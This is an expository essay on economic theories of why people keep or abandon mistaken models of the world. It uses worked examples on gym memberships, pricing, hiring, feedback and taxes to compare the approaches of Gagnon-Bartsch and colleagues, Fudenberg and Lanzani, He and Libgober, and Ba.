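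A woman is deciding whether to buy a gym membership that costs $60 a month. She thinks it is worth either $71 or $64 to her, and since both are more than the price, she buys it without working out which is right. It is actually worth $38 to her. She expects to go 12 to 14 times a month but goes only four or five times. Her error is stable because each day she asks only whether she wants to go, and none of her decisions requires her to count her visits or ask why she stayed at home. She would discover the error if she had to choose among several memberships and work out exactly what each was worth to her, because she would then have to keep track of how often she was tempted to stay at home. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that gym members do not realize how seldom they went in the past.

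A person can also discover an error while collecting data for another purpose, which the theory calls incidental learning. Suppose a new employee gets advice from two colleagues, one of whom copies the other. Both are right 80 percent of the time. She assumes they form their opinions independently. She knows how accurate the first colleague is, but thinks the second might be no better than a coin toss.

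If she always learns afterwards which advice was right, she can check the second colleague's record on its own. She finds that he is right 80 percent of the time, but she never compares the two colleagues. They always agree, so she is always 94 percent sure of their advice when she should be 80 percent sure.

If she never learns which advice was right, she can judge the second colleague only by how often he agrees with the first. She expects them to agree 68 percent of the time if he is good and 50 percent if he is not. Even at the 68 percent rate, the probability of 20 agreements in a row is only about 1 in 2,200, but they are certain if one colleague copies the other. Having less feedback therefore leads her to discover her mistake.

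### How certainty protects an error

Suppose a woman offers bagels to 100 office workers a day. She charges $1, and 60 of them buy, as she expects. She believes that only 30 would buy at $1.50, but 50 would, so she makes $60 a day instead of $75. Her revenue matches her forecasts, so she sees no need to look back at the few days when she charged more.

Now suppose she doesn't know whether her market is weak or strong. She thinks that 60 people would buy at $1 and 30 at $1.50 in a weak market, and 80 and 70 in a strong one. To decide on a price, she has to tally her sales at both prices. She finds that 50 people buy at $1.50, which fits neither case. If someone had truthfully told her at the start that the market was weak, she would have skipped the tally and stayed wrong. A consultant who shares her mistaken beliefs but doesn't know the market might therefore find an error that a seller who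 knows it never would.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues see this pattern in a bagel business that Steven Levitt studied in 2016. The owner, an economist by training, chose sensible quantities but set poor prices, and Levitt found the mistake in the owner's own records. They also cite a field experiment in which entrepreneurs made better revenue forecasts when researchers encouraged them to state and test hypotheses. This result fits the theory, though the exercise may have helped simply by making people think harder.

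The theory implies that some kinds of error last more easily than others. In settings that don't change over time, a person can stay wrong, whatever her goals, if she is certain of a single wrong answer, rules out something that really happens, or overlooks a feature that matters. People are more likely to discover that they have made too many distinctions than too few. A lender who thinks star signs affect repayment, but isn't sure how much, has a reason to compare repayment rates by sign and will find no difference. A lender who thinks employees and the self-employed are equally likely to repay has no reason to compare them, so she may not notice if their rates differ. This could explain why lasting categories tend to be too coarse rather than too fine.

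It also implies that a big error can last longer than a small one. If the patient were unsure whether 20 or 35 percent of untreated colds end quickly, and her decision to buy the medicine depended on the answer, she would keep track of untreated colds and find that the true figure is 50 percent.

The size of the loss from a wrong model has little effect on whether the model survives. In rational inattention, people pay more attention when they could lose more, but the patient compares only the gains she can imagine under her model. A larger loss from taking the ineffective medicine would not, by itself, lead her to pay attention to her untreated colds.

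It is less clear how far people can ignore what they think is irrelevant. In one experiment that Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite, many experienced radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. They missed one image on one occasion, whereas the theory concerns patterns that build up over years. Such patterns may be even easier to miss because no single observation looks strange, but people also have more chances to notice them.

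### Why the gambler's fallacy can last

People who commit the gambler's fallacy expect good luck to follow bad. They see many random sequences, which could teach them that streaks are more common than they thought. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies what happens when such people decide how long to keep searching.

Suppose managers score job candidates, whose scores are independent and average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A manager can hire the first candidate or see a second, whom she must then hire. She should hire the first if the score is above 50. But she believes that for every point the first candidate scores below the average, the second will tend to score half a point above it.

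The manager sees second candidates only after poor first ones, which average about 42, so she expects a rebound of 4 points. When the second candidates average 50, she concludes that they would have averaged 46 without the rebound. She passes on this belief, and the next managers become less choosy. Because they reject only worse first candidates, they expect a bigger rebound and are more disappointed. In the long run, managers believe that second candidates average about 44.9, and they hire anyone who scores above 46.6.

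To discover the fallacy, a manager would have to check whether second candidates do better when the first was worse. She may not do this if her attention is channeled, meaning that she attends only to data she considers useful under her model. She needs only three averages to estimate what her model leaves open: the scores of all first candidates, of the first candidates she rejected, and of the second candidates she saw. Her model can match all three exactly. She sees no reason to track how the first and second scores are related, because she is already certain of the answer.

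### When better-paid models spread

The people described so far keep or drop a model without comparing themselves with anyone else. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs, because children inherit them or people imitate the successful. Each generation fits its models to the data that the previous generation produced. Fudenberg and Lanzani test a wrong model by letting a few people adopt a wider one, which contains the old possibilities and some new ones. The old model survives the test if behaviour can return to what it was.

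If the wider model fits the existing data no better than the old one, the old behaviour can always continue. If it fits better, the old behaviour can end in two ways. The newcomers who hold the wider model may earn more and become more numerous. Or they may earn less but do something new, and people who still hold the old model may act differently after seeing the results.

Fudenberg and Lanzani illustrate the latter with thalidomide. Doctors already used the drug for insomnia, and they began to prescribe it for morning sickness after they noticed a similarity between the two conditions. The effects on unborn children were disastrous. But the tragedy also led to the discovery that thalidomide blocks the growth of blood vessels, and it later became a successful treatment for myeloma, a cancer.

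The outcome depends on how much wider the new model is. In a local change, a person also considers possibilities close to the old ones, while in a one-hypothesis change she drops one assumption completely and keeps the others.

#### The instructor who trusts criticism

One example is an instructor who overlooks regression to the mean. Performance in this example is measured in standard deviations from the average, and a student's next performance is independent of the last one and of anything the instructor says. She wants students to do well next time, but she also dislikes giving undeserved feedback. Criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one bothers her as much as if the student's next performance fell by twice the current one's distance from the average. Since her feedback doesn't affect performance, she should criticise below-average performances and praise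 the rest.

The instructor is certain that performance carries over fully from one occasion to the next, so she credits every change in average performance to her feedback. She comes to believe that criticism raises performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. Because of this perceived difference of 1.76, she criticises any performance less than 0.88 above the average, which covers 81 percent of students. She loses an average of 0.26 per student from the undeserved criticism.

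After a local change, a colleague might assume that only 90 percent of a performance carries over. This fits the data better, because the true figure is zero. She estimates the difference between criticism and praise at 1.59 and lowers her cutoff to 0.79, which reduces the average loss to 0.22. She does slightly better than the others, so her model spreads. After a one-hypothesis change, she would instead drop the assumption about carry-over, discover that feedback has no effect, and avoid the loss completely.

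The instructor's error therefore fails the evolutionary test, but channeled attention could preserve it. She needs to know only the average change after criticism and after praise, and her model can match both. She has no reason to check whether the worst performers improve most. This extends the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues somewhat, because their main results assume that a person's actions don't affect what she can learn.

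#### Why a better fit can pay less

A wider model that is still wrong may fit the data better and lead to worse decisions. One example is the seller who chooses between prices of 2 and 10 and underestimates how steeply demand falls. On average she would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price would bring in 68 and the high price 20. Her best fit predicts sales of 33.3 and 6.7, which makes the two prices look equally good. In the equilibrium described earlier, 35 out of 36 such sellers charge the low price.

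Now suppose a few sellers consider the possibility that demand is slightly higher and falls slightly more steeply as the price rises. Almost all the data come from the low price, where sales are a little higher than the old model predicts, so these sellers conclude that demand is higher overall. That makes the high price look better. They switch to it, take in 20, and die out. If more than about 3 percent of sellers had been charging the high price, these few would have learned mainly that demand falls steeply. They would then have charged the low price and taken over.

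Dropping a whole assumption can backfire too. Fudenberg and Lanzani show this with the taxpayer who thinks a progressive tax is a fixed share of income. In a simple version, the true tax is 10 percent on income up to $50,000 and 60 percent on income above that. She can aim for an income of $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and she is equally likely to end up $10,000 above or below her target. To her, the extra effort for the two higher targets is as bad as losing $8,000 and $15,000, respectively.

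She aims for $50,000, so she sees average tax rates of 10 percent on $40,000 and 18.3 percent on $60,000. If she believes in a single rate, she puts it at 14.2 percent. A newcomer allows the average rate to rise steadily with income, and this model fits both figures exactly. The table shows what each target is worth after tax and effort:

| Target income | True value | As it seems with a single rate | As it seems with a rising rate |
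|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $27,000 | $25,750 | $27,833 |
| $40,000 | $28,000 | $26,333 | $27,583 |
| $50,000 | $27,500 | $27,917 | $27,500 |

The newcomer is right that the tax rate rises, but she assumes it rises as quickly at low incomes as it does around $50,000, so she thinks low incomes are taxed very lightly. She aims for $30,000 and ends up $500 worse off than the people who believe in a single rate, so the single-rate model survives.

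#### Varied tastes and revealing data

The buyer who thinks price and quality are unrelated can pass the test for another reason. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version, an item is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its owner, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and it is worth 3.1 more to the buyer. A bid of 3 would earn her 2.27 on average. She instead bids 2 and earns 1.90, because she judges from the items she gets at that price that a bid of 3 would earn only 1.85. A newcomer who allows for a link between price and quality learns nothing useful, because nobody has ever bought an item whose owner would refuse a bid of 2.

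If some buyers valued the items more and bid 3, buyers would learn from the shared records what the better items are worth. Fudenberg and Lanzani therefore expect this kind of error to be rarer where people's tastes vary. A field study could test this by comparing markets with similar goods but different mixes of buyers.

### Errors that win against rivals

When people act alone, nobody can do better on average than a person who knows the truth and uses it. But in a game, an error can benefit the person who makes it, because others respond to it. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) analyses which models spread when people with different models meet and can recognise each other's type.

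One error that can succeed resembles an illusion of control, in which a person thinks that results depend only on what she does. Suppose two firms choose how much to sell, and the price is $12 minus $1 for each unit they sell in total. Two owners who understand this each sell 4 units and earn $16. Suppose instead that one owner believes the price depends only on her own sales, falling by 50 cents per unit from a starting price she doesn't know. Her rival understands the market and sells half of what remains after subtracting her sales from 12 units. The price she sees is therefore exactly $6 minus 50 cents for each unit she sells, which fits her model perfectly. She sells 6 units and earns $18, while her rival earns $9.

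Because she learns from data, she would revise her estimate if the market doubled in size and sell 12 units, which is again the most profitable amount to commit to against such a rival. An owner who was certain of one wrong demand curve would not adjust. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober give conditions under which only models that leave their holders something to learn can invade a population whose model is correct.

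In this example, the error is less useful once it is common. Two owners who both have it sell 4.8 units each and earn about $11.50, while an owner with a correct model who meets one of them earns about $13, so neither model can drive out the other. He and Libgober show that a model can also do badly when rare and well when common, because its holders learn different things from playing each other than from playing others. The error's advantage in this example also depends on rivals knowing whom they face, which is more plausible in a market with two firms than in one with thousands.

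### Switching to a rival model

Cuimin Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes someone who uses one model at a time but keeps a competing one in mind. She updates her beliefs within her current model as usual. She switches if the probability of the data under the competing model, divided by their probability under her current one, exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1.

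Suppose the coin observer who has settled on a 0.6 chance of heads compares that model with a fair coin, and switches if the fair coin makes the data 20 times as probable. If the coin is fair, she will typically switch after about 150 flips. The threshold also limits mistaken switches, since if the chance of heads really were 0.6, the probability that she would ever switch is at most 1 in 20.

The buyer whose bid has settled at about 13.3 may never switch to a model that links price and quality. At a constant bid, her current model accounts for both the share of owners who accept and the quality of what they sell, so the other model can't explain them any better. Her choice of model then depends on what she saw while her bids were still changing.

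When two models fit equally well, a person who switches between them in the way Ba describes settles on the one with the smaller learning coefficient, according to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026). The coefficient tends to be lower for explanations that need fewer exact coincidences. For example, a worker with a stalled career might suppose that she has no ability, or that she has some and her circumstances exactly cancel it. The second explanation has the higher coefficient because it needs more to be exactly right, so she would settle on the first, even if both are false.

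### Where the theories disagree

| | What ends an error | The alternative | Do actions affect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues | Noticed data that are far too unlikely | Usually the truth | No |
| Fudenberg and Lanzani | Better-paid actions or revealing new data | A somewhat wider model, often still wrong | Yes |
| He and Libgober | Lower earnings than people with another model | Another model, right or wrong | Yes, and so do other players |
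| Ba | A competing model that fits much better | The competing models she has in mind | Yes |

These differences lead to opposite predictions about the same person. If the taxpayer judged models by fit, as in Ba's theory, she would give up the single-rate model and lose money as a result. If people copied whoever earned most, that model would survive. The instructor's belief in criticism could last if attention were channeled, but would disappear if instructors imitated their more successful colleagues. To predict either case, an economist has to know whether people judge models by their fit or by their users' earnings. Earnings are often easier to see than the reasons behind them, but a taxpayer may know neither her neighbours' models nor how much effort they make.

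Using the true model as the alternative makes it easy to define when an error is exposed, but people who sense that something is wrong may not think of the true model. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite the base-rate experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel as evidence that people faced with unexplained data make small adjustments and don't usually arrive at the correct model. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues leave open what a person believes after she abandons a model, so their theory is better at predicting which errors people will never question than what will replace the others.

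The theories also differ in how they treat errors that last only because nobody experiments. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues exclude them by assuming that people can observe the results of options they didn't choose. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, these errors are the most likely to survive, because no wider model can fit better than one that already fits everything people's current actions reveal.

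### How memory changes the tests

A poor memory can help expose a wrong model. Suppose a manager gives an employee important work if she thinks he succeeds at more than half his jobs. She believes his success rate is either 40 or 60 percent, but it is really 80. With a complete archive, she can check each morning whether he has succeeded more than half the time and ignore the exact figure, so she never learns that she underrates him. If she can't look up old results, and knows it, she has to keep a running count for later decisions. A count of 80 successes in 100 jobs is more than 9,000 times as likely under the true rate as under 60 percent, so it can alert her to her mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that limits on memory can promote incidental learning in this way.

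Selective recall has the opposite effect. Suppose an observer believes that a fair coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads. If she remembers all of 1,000 flips, she will find that they are about 700 million times more likely with a fair coin than with the coin she believes in. The open-minded observer who forgets a third of the tails also believes the probability is 0.6, but that matches the flips she remembers exactly. If someone suggests that the coin is fair, she will find that those flips are about 20 million times less likely with a fair coin.

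A person with selective memory and an open mind has less reason to suspect an error than a person with a wrong model. She can notice everything she recalls, compare her belief with any alternative, and still find that her belief fits best. A wider model can't help her, because hers already includes every possibility. If she earns less than other people, she might copy what they do without changing her mind about the coin.
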